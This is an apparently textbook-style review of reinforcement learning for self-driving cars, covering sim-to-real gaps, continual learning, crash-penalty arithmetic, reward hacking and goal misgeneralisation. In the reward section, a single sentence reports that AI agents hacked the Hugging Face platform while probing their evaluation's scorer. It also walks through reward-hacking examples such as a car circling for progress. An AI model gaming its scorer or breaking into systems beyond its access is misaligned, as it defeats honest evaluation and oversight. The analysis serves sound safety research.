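Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an agent faces one of two equally likely environments and has two manoeuvres, each suited to a different environment. A manoeuvre gains 1 point per step in the environment it suits and loses 2 in the other, while waiting scores zero. Trying a manoeuvre loses half a point on average, but an agent with memory can use the result to choose the right manoeuvre from then on, so it recovers the expected loss on the next step. If the wrong manoeuvre loses 1,000 points, recovering the expected loss takes about 500 further steps. A driver usually has safer ways to find out, such as slowing down or edging forward to see past a parked lorry. A policy will learn these only if training includes situations where the information is worth the delay.

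An agent can also use what it has learned to plan. Before acting, it uses a model of the environment to predict where several courses of action would lead, so it can find a route it never practised. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that planning at decision time improved performance outside the training tasks, especially when the agent reasoned only about the relevant parts of the scene. Zhao also found that most agents that generate their own intermediate goals pursued goals that their models had made up and that they could not reach. Training a separate component to reject unreachable goals led to significant improvements. This check matters most in unfamiliar places, where the model's predictions rest on the least data.

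### Learning that continues after deployment

Memory, tests and planning do not change the network's weights. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should also keep changing their weights. Their argument applies to systems that cannot reach the best possible policy through training but still receive a trustworthy reward signal in use. Any fixed policy for such a system can be improved, and the reward indicates where. They add that the world changes after deployment. The agent's own actions alter it, equipment wears out, people revise their goals, and situations arise that training did not cover.

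In a simulation of wear, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there while rust built up in the joint. One agent kept learning throughout, and copies of its policy were taken at regular intervals and run without further learning. When the simulation was run without rust, copies taken after the agent had learned the task did as well as the agent itself. As rust increased the friction, the copies got worse because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the agent that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance.

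They also describe two commercial systems. The code editor Cursor retrains its suggestion feature on users' responses every one and a half to two hours, which led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with passengers, and it credits the system with more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. Continued learning can therefore work at scale. In both cases, however, a bad decision only wastes a little of someone's time, and the company can measure success directly. Driving has no comparably reliable reward, and Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that have one.

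The most serious objection to learning by trial and error on a road is that it requires trying actions that may turn out badly, and other road users have not agreed to take part. Behdin and colleagues point to research on safe exploration and recommend keeping a fallback policy ready. Developers can also avoid deliberate experiments by training the system on moments when a human driver takes over, which reduces the danger but limits what the system can discover.

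A changing policy also needs repeated validation. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe when the world changes around it, and that monitoring should continue throughout deployment. They are right about fixed policies, but monitoring is slow when the failures that matter are rare. To be 95% confident that a policy crashes less than once per million kilometres, a developer needs about three million kilometres without a crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars averaging 50 km/h would take 60 hours to drive that far. If the policy changed every two hours, as Cursor's does, each version would be replaced long before the fleet had finished testing it.

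Finally, a network that learns something new can lose old skills, because training changes the same weights that store them. A car that keeps learning through a dry summer may brake worse on ice the following winter. Behdin and colleagues mention this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, but consider it a problem with current methods, not a reason to stop learning. A more cautious approach for cars is to collect experience from the whole fleet, retrain centrally, and test each new version on old and new situations before release. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a form of continued learning, but they object that people then decide when and how the agent updates. In a car, making that decision gives people a chance to catch a bad update.

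### Where the guarantee ends

Proposition 5.1 holds only if the true environment was drawn from the agent's prior. If the prior gives an environment zero probability, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the agent observes. Suppose that in every environment the prior allows, only traffic lights control junctions. The best policy for that epistemic POMDP may ignore a police officer waving cars through a red light. Adding memory would not fix this, because the officer's gestures carry no information in any of those environments.

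A prior can also include the right environment but give it the wrong probability. If it gives icy roads a thousandth of their true probability, the policy may take risks on ice that it should avoid. Even with a correct prior, the guarantee covers only average return, so the best policy can do very badly in a few environments if it gains enough in the others.

In practice, developers usually choose a prior indirectly, through the network, the training data and the range of environments the simulator can produce. Domain randomisation widens that range by varying the simulator's parameters, but only the parameters that someone thought to include. If every simulated car brakes the instant the policy commands it, training does not reward the policy for checking whether a real car responds more slowly.

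## How a simulator differs from the world it stands for

A policy trained in a simulator learns the simulator's errors along with the task. To see how much this matters, researchers score the same policy on the same measure in the simulator and in the real world. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write the difference as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

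Here $\psi_s$ is the score in simulation, $\psi_r$ is the score in reality, and $G$ is the gap. Earlier, $G$ stood for the return.

The gap between simulated and real performance depends on the policy as well as the simulator. An error in simulating hard braking does not affect a policy that never brakes hard. But training selects for high simulated scores, so it favours behaviour that scores better in the simulator than it would in the world. If simulated tyres never slip, for example, the fastest way round a simulated bend may be one that would make a real car skid. The gap can therefore widen while the simulated score improves.

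Liu and colleagues divide the sources of the gap between simulator and world into four, a scheme they take from robotics and also apply to language-model agents. In an observation gap, the policy receives different inputs in the real world than in the simulator. In an action gap, the machine does something other than what the policy commanded. In a transition gap, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state than it would in the simulator. In a reward gap, the simulated reward does not match the real goal.

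### Three errors on one street

Suppose a car is approaching a delivery van parked half in its lane. The simulator can give the policy the exact positions of the van and of a cyclist hidden behind it. A real car has to estimate positions from its sensors, which cannot detect the hidden cyclist and may misplace the van by half a metre. A policy trained on exact positions may plan to pass the van with 30 centimetres to spare, because that was always enough in training, and an error of half a metre could then make the car hit the van.

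The policy then turns the front wheels by 5 degrees. In the simulator they turn immediately, an assumption most simulators make, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025). The real steering might turn them only 4 degrees after a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which the car moves two metres closer to the van.

If the car brakes instead, its stopping distance is $v^2 / 2\mu g$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. It stops in 6.4 metres with $\mu = 0.8$, a reasonable value for dry asphalt, but needs 12.7 metres on a slippery road with $\mu = 0.4$. Tyre behaviour also varies with temperature, load and inflation pressure. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025) considers it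 infeasible to model all such effects accurately.

The boundaries are partly conventional, since a steering delay could also count as a transition error. The division still helps developers decide what to measure. They can compare detected positions with surveyed ones, commanded steering with delivered steering, and predicted braking distances with actual ones.

### How small errors grow

At 36 km/h, a car with 2.9 metres between its axles and a constant, uncorrected steering error of one degree is 30 centimetres off its path after one second, 1.2 metres after two and 2.7 metres after three. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the sideways error that grows in the same way. If the path's curvature is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the error after a time $T$ at speed $v$ is at most $v^2T^2\epsilon/2$.

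A policy that steers using camera images will normally correct the drift, but its corrections go through the same faulty steering. If it was trained with steering that responds instantly, it detects no change for 0.2 seconds, steers further, and overshoots when both commands take effect. The car starts to weave, which points the camera at odd angles and puts the car in situations that were rare in training, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong. Separate tests of the camera and the steering can miss this problem because the errors amplify each other only when the policy is driving.

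### Breakout through a camera

Few experiments introduce the sources of error one at a time. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) did so by training a deep Q-network to play the Atari game Breakout for 10 million steps in each of three set-ups. In the simulation, the emulator supplied the screen image directly and waited for each action. In the camera set-up, a camera filmed the screen, but the game still waited. In the full set-up, the game ran on another computer at 60 frames per second without waiting, and the agent played through an emulated keyboard that held each key for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists.

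Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for an average human. Each figure is the mean of the middle half of the scores from 100 test games.

| Trained in | Tested in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 11.61 |
| Simulation | Camera set-up | 0.01 |
| Simulation | Full set-up | 0.02 |
| Camera set-up | Camera set-up | 0.65 |
| Full set-up | Full set-up | 0.49 |

The camera alone was enough to reduce a player eleven times better than a person to random play. The filmed image was slightly blurred, dim and distorted, but a person could still have played from it. Because the score had already reached the floor, the experiment cannot show how much the keyboard and the running clock would have cost the simulation-trained agent. (The abstract reports a 1,160% decline, which is the difference of 11.6 expressed as a percentage of the human score.)

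Training on the real equipment helped, but it took 19 days instead of about seven hours, and the agents learned to play only with the camera in one exact position. When Zhou and colleagues moved the cropped area of the camera image up by five pixels, both agents trained with a camera fell to 0.02.

The experiment covers one game with one training run per set-up, and the simulation-trained agent had no preparation for camera input. It shows how badly an unprepared policy can fail, but gives little evidence of what the usual remedies can achieve.

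### Training across many simulators

If nobody knows the real steering delay, a developer can train the policy on many delays. Domain randomisation draws a set of simulator parameters $\xi$, such as grip, mass and delay, for each episode. The developer chooses the distribution $p(\xi)$ they come from, and training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

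*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes randomising the appearance of a scene from randomising its physics. Varying the colour of the road teaches a policy to ignore colour, but the policy cannot ignore grip because the right action depends on it. A policy without the memory to infer grip from the car's response has to settle for behaviour that is tolerable on every surface.

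That compromise hurts performance more as the range widens. Suppose $\mu$ runs from 0.8 on dry asphalt down to 0.1 on ice. A car travelling at 13 km/h on ice needs about the same distance to stop as one travelling at 36 km/h on dry asphalt. If the penalty for a collision is high enough, a policy that cannot tell the surfaces apart will drive slowly on dry roads too. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) reports that randomisation often produces overly conservative behaviour of this kind and does not make the simulator more accurate.

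A narrow range may leave out the real car. *World Models* (2026) describes a proof that a randomised policy can transfer without any real-world data, provided that the simulated environments cover the real one well enough. That condition is hard to meet because randomisation changes the numbers in a physics engine but not its equations. In aquaplaning, for example, the tyres ride up on a film of water and lose their grip above a certain speed. A physics engine in which friction does not depend on speed cannot reproduce this, whatever value of $\mu$ the developer chooses.

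OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known early use of the method. Zhou and colleagues report that the first version involved 16 tracking cameras around a five-fingered hand and a team of 16 people. In 2019, OpenAI trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Training started with one fixed simulator and automatically widened each parameter's range as the policy improved, so developers didn't have to choose each range manually. The policy was a neural network with memory, which let it adjust to the hand it was controlling. A conventional program chose which faces to turn, while the network controlled the fingers. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26.

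### Making the simulator match the machine

Measuring the real car reduces the guesswork. In system identification, developers record the car's states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, then look for the parameters with which the simulator best reproduces the recording. If $f_\xi(s,a)$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state, a simple version is

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \left\| s_{t+1} - f_\xi(s_t, a_t) \right\|^2$$

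If the real car takes 12.7 metres to stop from 36 km/h, fitting the simulator to that distance may lower its friction coefficient $\mu$ from 0.8 to 0.4. But weak brakes on a dry road could produce the same distance. In that case, the simulator will underestimate how fast the car can corner, so the recordings need to include cornering as well as braking. A fit made on warm tyres may also be wrong on a cold morning. Steinecker and colleagues note that learned models of a car's dynamics are typically specific to one vehicle and sensitive to changes in its load, tyres and road surface.

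Grounding methods keep the simulator and learn a correction that brings its transitions closer to the real ones. One such method, grounded action transformation, changes the action before the simulator carries it out. If recordings show that a 5-degree steering command turns the real car as much as a 4-degree command turns the simulated one, the simulator applies 4 degrees whenever the policy outputs 5. A learned correction can include effects that no simulator parameter represents, as long as they appear in the recordings. But as the policy improves, it may start driving in ways that the recordings don't cover, so the correction is a guess in those cases.

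### A translation layer on a full-size van

Developers can also keep the policy's simplified inputs and outputs and translate between them and the real world. Huang and colleagues did this with a full-size electric Ford van. They trained the policy in the driving simulator CARLA, where it received an exact overhead map of its surroundings, with separate layers for road, vehicles, pedestrians and other categories. On the van, a pretrained network labelled the pixels in one front camera's image, and a geometric projection turned the labels into a map in the same format.

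The projected map was poor. On 200 simulated frames, the overlap between its road area and the true one was 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. For vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings, the overlap was below 0.01. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy on exact maps for about a million steps, then for another half million on maps made from simulated camera images by the same process. This let the policy adapt to the errors in such maps before it was used on the road.

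The policy chooses a speed and a curvature $\kappa$ for the vehicle's path instead of a steering command. A controller then sets the wheel angle to $\arctan(L\kappa)$, where $L$ is the distance between the axles. A bend with a radius of 20 metres requires a wheel angle of 8.2 degrees in the simulated car and 10.4 degrees in the longer van, but the policy's output is the same for both. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes.

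The translation lowered the success rate even inside the simulator. On ten test routes, the rate was 57% with exact maps and direct control, 37% with the new actions, and 27% when the policy also used the projected map. The original policy, given the projected map without any adaptation, succeeded in 20% of runs. The last two rates correspond to 8 and 6 successes in 30 runs each, which is weak evidence that the adaptation helped.

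Without any training on real driving, the policy controlled the van successfully in 18 of 20 trials when following a car, 16 of 20 when passing a stationary obstacle, and 15 of 20 at a stop sign. A second policy, trained with a less informative reward, used the same translation layer and succeeded in 14, 5 and 2 trials respectively. Translation lets a policy operate a real vehicle, but the policy must already have learned the right behaviour.

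These rates are higher than the 27% in simulation because the tasks were easier. The simulated routes had dense traffic and traffic lights, while the van drove isolated scenarios on two streets on a single day, along a pre-recorded route and at no more than 15 km/h. The low speed also reduced the effect of steering errors, since a given curvature error moves a vehicle sideways only about a sixth as far in the same time at 15 km/h as at 36 km/h. Subtracting the real rates from the simulated one would give a negative gap, which would be meaningless because $G(\pi)$ requires the same measure in both settings.

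Huang and colleagues also prove a weak lower bound on the real return. One term multiplies the difference between the distributions of adapted training observations and real ones by $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With their discount factor of 0.98, this multiplier is 5,000 times $R_{\max}$, while no policy can earn a return above 50 times $R_{\max}$. If the two distributions' probabilities for some event differ by two percentage points, the bound allows even the worst possible return.

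Translation also doesn't help with unfamiliar places. The policy was trained in one simulated town, and its success rate in four others was 0 to 10%, with or without the translation layer.

Steinecker and colleagues use a policy that drives a virtual car with simplified physics, while a conventional controller makes the real car follow the virtual one. If the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for a step, and if the real car gets ahead, the virtual car takes two steps at once. They tested this on a 1.9-kilometre route at a closed site, at up to about 40 km/h, and report that the simulator-trained policy transferred without further training. Its task was to reproduce a path and speed recorded from a human driver. The method depends on the virtual car choosing paths that the real tyres can follow, so the researchers set conservative limits on the virtual car's acceleration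 and steering rate.

### Mixing simulated and real experience

A small amount of real data can help a lot when training combines it with simulation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, tested this with a robot arm and two pretrained models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had to pick up and place objects, push the cube named in an instruction, open a drawer, and close one. For each task, the researchers collected 20 to 50 demonstrations by controlling the real arm remotely and generated 1,000 more in simulation.

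Their method first trains the model to copy both sets of demonstrations. It then runs reinforcement learning in the simulator while continuing to penalise the model for departing from the real demonstrations. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

The first term falls as the simulated reward rises, the second measures errors in copying the real demonstrations, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The table gives the average success rate on the real arm.

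| Pretrained model | Copying real demonstrations | Copying real and simulated ones | With reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

On the pick-and-place task, Shi and colleagues also trained π0.5 without any real demonstrations of the task, and it succeeded in 6.3% of real trials. A version trained with heavy visual randomisation, using 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds, reached 10.9%. Training only to copy the real demonstrations gave 71.9%, and the full method gave 81.3%. The randomised version varied only the appearance of the scene, so its low success rate is not evidence against randomising the physics. Shi and colleagues tested one trained model per condition in two sessions, so the full method's advantage over copying alone is uncertain, but the difference between having some real data and having none is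 much too large to be noise.

The approach suits a robot arm, where a person can safely demonstrate the whole task in an afternoon, but developers of driving policies most want a simulator for emergencies, which nobody can safely demonstrate.

### Where transfer works

Some simulator-trained policies have performed very well on real machines. Steinecker and colleagues count autonomous drone racing among the notable successes of reinforcement learning. In 2023, Swift, a drone built at the University of Zurich, raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Its developers trained its policy in a simulator and used data from real flights to correct for errors in the drone's position estimates and for forces the simulator left out. Zhou and colleagues describe how DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Centre trained a controller in a simulator and then used it on a real tokamak, a machine that confines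 hot plasma with magnetic fields. The controller read magnetic measurements and set the voltages of the coils that shape the plasma.

In both cases, the outcome depends mainly on physics that engineers can write down and quantities they can measure on the machine the policy will control. The laws of motion are the same in the laboratory and the race, and the gates do not move in response to the drone. Lap times and plasma shapes are easy to measure, so engineers can compare simulated scores directly with real ones. Frequent sensor readings also let the policy correct small errors before they grow.

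An agent trained in a simulator can still fail at a physical task. The Rubik's cube hand failed on most of the hardest scrambles, even though only the cube reacts to the hand. Fingers slide, stick and deform as they touch an object, and a slight error in a contact can make the hand drop the cube instead of turning it.

Driving tasks differ in how much they depend on other people's behaviour. Following a path on an empty road depends mostly on the vehicle, and engineers can calibrate a simulated vehicle using measurements of a real one. Passing a cyclist also depends on how the cyclist responds, which engineers can't learn by measuring tyres or steering.

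## When the reward is not the goal

A driving simulator has to score the policy as well as simulate the car. The rules of chess define winning as the goal, but the designer of a driving reward has to guess what matters on a trip and express it in numbers.

Guessing which reward will match the goal gets harder once other people are involved, even in a game. As Ma, Subramanian and colleagues point out in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), early racing agents drove alone on the track, so designers could simply reward short lap times. Racing against other cars adds rules and etiquette. Most people recognise a driver who wins with good sportsmanship, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards that behaviour.

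### Faulty rewards and faulty lessons

A reward can leave out something that matters. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a car rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort may accelerate and brake harshly, because a rough ride doesn't reduce its reward.

Reward hacking can be as simple as driving in circles. A car paid for forward progress earns more on every lap without ever arriving.

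Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. Suppose every pedestrian in training uses a striped crossing. A policy that brakes for stripes will avoid collisions in training as reliably as one that brakes for people, but it may hit someone who crosses elsewhere.

A developer can find out whether the reward or the policy is at fault by computing the return for a recording of the bad behaviour. The circling car gets a high return, and the harsh ride gets at least as high a return as a smooth one, so in both cases the reward is wrong. The car that hits a pedestrian gets a low return, so the problem is what the policy learned.

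Omission and hacking overlap. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if two policies exist such that

$$\hat{J}(\pi_1) > \hat{J}(\pi_2) \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi_1) < J^*(\pi_2)$$

Here $\hat{J}$ is the expected return under the written reward and $J^*$ is the expected return under the true one. A reward without a comfort term is hackable if harsh braking saves time, because the rougher policy then scores higher.

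Agents outside games can also focus on how they are scored. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand their evaluation's scorer.

### What a crash has to cost

Suppose a policy earns +1 for arriving, −1 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, with no discounting. If it crashes with probability $p$, its expected reward for setting off is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$. This is above 0 whenever $p$ is below one half, so a car that crashes on 49% of its trips still earns more on average by setting off than by staying parked.

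With a crash penalty of $C$, setting off pays when

$$(1-p) - pC > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{1}{1+C}$$

The crash penalty $C$ has to be 999,999 to rule out driving when more than one trip in a million ends in a crash. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested penalties between 1 and 5 against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If we ignore the small charge for each action, a penalty of 1 rules out driving only when more than one trip in two ends in a crash, and a penalty of 5 only when more than one in six does.

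Even when the crash penalty $C$ is low, a policy earns more reward by avoiding crashes if it can do so without losing reward elsewhere. But the penalty also determines how much risk is worth taking during a trip. If a risky overtaking manoeuvre earns an extra 0.1 for arriving early, it is worth an added crash probability of up to almost 5% when $C = 1$, but only up to about one in ten million when $C = 999{,}999$.

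In 2021, Knox and colleagues ran a similar test on published driving rewards. They reviewed 19 papers, examined ten closely, and could do the calculation for nine, which dated from 2017 to 2020. For each reward, they compared a drive that crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher.

They then added a successful trip and worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked were equally good. None of the nine rewards required an agent to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still score at least as well as staying parked. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, the crash rate for that age group multiplied by 37, and one of the nine rewards was written for a racing game, but a factor of 2,000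 is too large for either caveat to matter much.

Designers may set the penalty low on purpose, because a beginner that crashes on most trips does better to stay parked if $C$ is 1 or more, and it can't learn to drive while parked. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents whose only reward signal was a collision penalty settled at speeds close to zero, and that large safety penalties often made another agent overly cautious. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves.

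They also suggest choosing the true value by expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $20, a death counts 580,000 times as much as an arrival, and setting off is worthwhile only if the chance of a fatal crash is below about one in 580,000. Someone still has to decide what value to put on harms such as frightening a cyclist.

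### Learning from events that almost never happen

A correct penalty may be nearly impossible to learn from because it can make the return vary so widely. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a policy whose return is $-r$ if it crashes, which happens with probability $p$, and between −1 and 1 otherwise. When $r$ is at least $1/p$, the variance of the return is roughly $pr^2$.

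With one crash per million trips and a penalty of a million, the return per trip has a variance of about a million and a standard deviation of about 1,000, although an ordinary trip earns only about 1. The error in an average over $n$ trips is $1000/\sqrt{n}$, so estimating the policy's expected return to within 0.1 takes around 100 million trips. Almost every batch of training data contains no crash, and therefore no information about the penalty, while the rare batch with a crash can produce an enormous update based on one event. The problem gets worse as the policy gets safer, because there are fewer crashes to learn from.

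One way around this is to give the agent more frequent warnings. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, helps produce a reward at every step. The paper reports that the agent learned safe policies even with no collision penalty, provided that it earned no further reward after a collision. Safety then depends on how well the vision-language model judges danger.

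Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead take safety out of the reward. In their design, a learned policy chooses what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each nearby vehicle. A conventional planner then looks for the path that best fits these desires under hard constraints, which rule out any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position. As long as the constraints are adequate, the policy can choose badly without causing a crash.

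They demonstrated the design in simulation, on a merge where cars from both sides have to cross, and say the demonstration is not a reproducible experiment. The planned path covered one second. At 16 metres per second, the speed in their example, a car needs about two seconds to stop on dry asphalt, so a path with no conflict in the next second can still lead to an unavoidable crash. A longer path would require predicting other drivers further ahead. A rigid constraint can also be wrong, for example if it forbids crossing a solid line when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane.

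### More terms, more loopholes

Designers often respond to bad behaviour by adding reward terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists terms for safety, progress, comfort and obeying rules. These include a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which an agent can collect indefinitely by staying parked.

Many of these terms reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving instead of the outcome itself, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm and training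 time used during tuning.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a loophole in the reward of Roach, a popular reinforcement learning system for the CARLA simulator. Roach rewards the car for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car earns reward by standing still there. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to wait through the green light to earn more reward at the next red one. Many eventually stopped doing this, but the trained policies still drove unusually slowly towards green lights.

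Their replacement pays mainly for progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in time step $t$. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is normally 1 but falls below 1 when the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode, and $T$ subtracts one more point. The car can earn at most 100 points over the whole route, so it gains nothing by waiting.

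The driving score combines progress with penalties for infractions. When each update averaged 256 samples, agents trained with the Roach reward scored 34, and those trained with the simpler reward scored 21. With 1,024 samples per update, the Roach agents' score fell to 2 because training got stuck on policies that barely drove, while agents trained with the simpler reward scored 38. After 300 million samples, the simpler reward produced a score of 64. All of these results come from simulation, where the agents had exact information about their surroundings.

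The simpler reward still favors crashing over staying parked, because a car that follows the rules until it crashes halfway keeps 49 points and a parked car gets none. Jaeger and colleagues keep the collision penalty small so that it does not discourage driving early in training. They also argue, correctly, that a flawless drive earns the most, but no real policy is flawless, and deciding whether one is fit for the road means comparing imperfect drives with not driving at all. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping a separate true reward for such judgements. They also point out that rewarding progress gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

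*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) argues that adding objectives into one number loses their order of importance, and ranks them instead. Designers then don't have to decide how many comfortable trips are worth one crash. But under a strict ranking, even the smallest reduction in crash risk outweighs any amount of progress, which again favours staying parked.

### Rewards that people help to choose

People can often say which of two examples of driving is better even when they can't explain why. Ma and colleagues used this kind of comparison to design rewards for Gran Turismo 7. A language model wrote several reward functions from a short description of the task, and the system trained an agent on each. A vision-language model compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and one of the researchers gave written feedback on the winner. The language model then revised the reward.

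From the second round on, the system discarded unpromising rewards before training. It scored each new reward by the share of earlier comparisons it agreed with minus the share it disagreed with, so scores ranged from −1 to 1. Ma and colleagues report agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that experts had refined by hand, but they tested one car on one track. The comparisons came from a model, so the filter will miss any kind of bad driving that the model misses.

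Automatic tuning can also use scores from held-out environments. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) train policies with many shaped rewards and keep the shaping whose policy scores best on the original reward in environments with different physics. In simulated control tasks, this beat ordinary PPO on unseen environments and roughly matched domain randomisation. The method assumes that the original reward is right, so it can reduce overfitting but cannot find a goal that the reward leaves out.

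Learned rewards are also hard to check. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate one without already knowing the true reward. Many methods also learn only how to weight terms that a designer has chosen. Developers can add recordings of human driving, which contain habits that nobody wrote into the reward, or build systems that remain uncertain about what people want.

### The coin that moved

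An agent trained with a perfect reward can still learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level, then tested them with the coin at random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but nothing in training distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end.

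Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider pursuing the wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach much worse situations than an incompetent one would.

The coin often lies in the agent's path, so counting the coins it collects can hide the problem. In a replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek the coin out.

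Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

The number of such levels needed depends on the task. Suppose a car learns to follow the vehicle ahead through junctions instead of obeying the traffic light, and that the vehicle ahead runs a red light in one training episode in 10,000. If returns lie between 0 and 1, following it lowers the average return by at most 0.0001, which may be too small for training to correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if the share of levels that separate the two goals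 is no larger than training's margin of error.

They propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on level $c$ and what the policy earns there:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi)$$

An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the policy trains on them. A policy that follows other cars through red lights has high regret wherever following cars conflicts with obeying the lights, so the adversary makes those cases common in training. If the policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

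In one experiment, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. When training levels were drawn at random, the mouse kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of them had the cheese elsewhere. With all the regret-based methods of choosing levels, it learned to find the cheese when only 1% did. The most flexible of these methods, when given the exact best return for every level, succeeded in all three test environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one.

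The exact best return is rarely known outside such mazes. The practical version instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved on a level, which is too low if the agent has never found the solution. With this estimate, the flexible method did worse than random training on a harder task with keys and chests. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have thought about.

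### Looking for unintended solutions

It would help to know in advance which wrong goal a policy is likely to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape usually mattered more to 108 agents trained to find coloured shapes in mazes. The two studies used different networks and objects, so neither result gives a designer a general rule.

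Brown and Young also found that agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when those features no longer earned reward. A driving policy trained in one simulator and then another may therefore keep a preference from the first. In the mazes, their method accurately predicted such preferences from the order of training, but nobody has shown that it works for driving.

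To find faults in the reward, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded drive with undesirable behaviour and changing as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original drive earns more reward than the edited one, the reward probably has a loophole. Finding faults in what the policy learned requires testing it in new situations, and someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can design the test. For example, if they suspect that the policy follows the car ahead instead of the traffic light, they can test it at a junction where that car moves off while the light is red.

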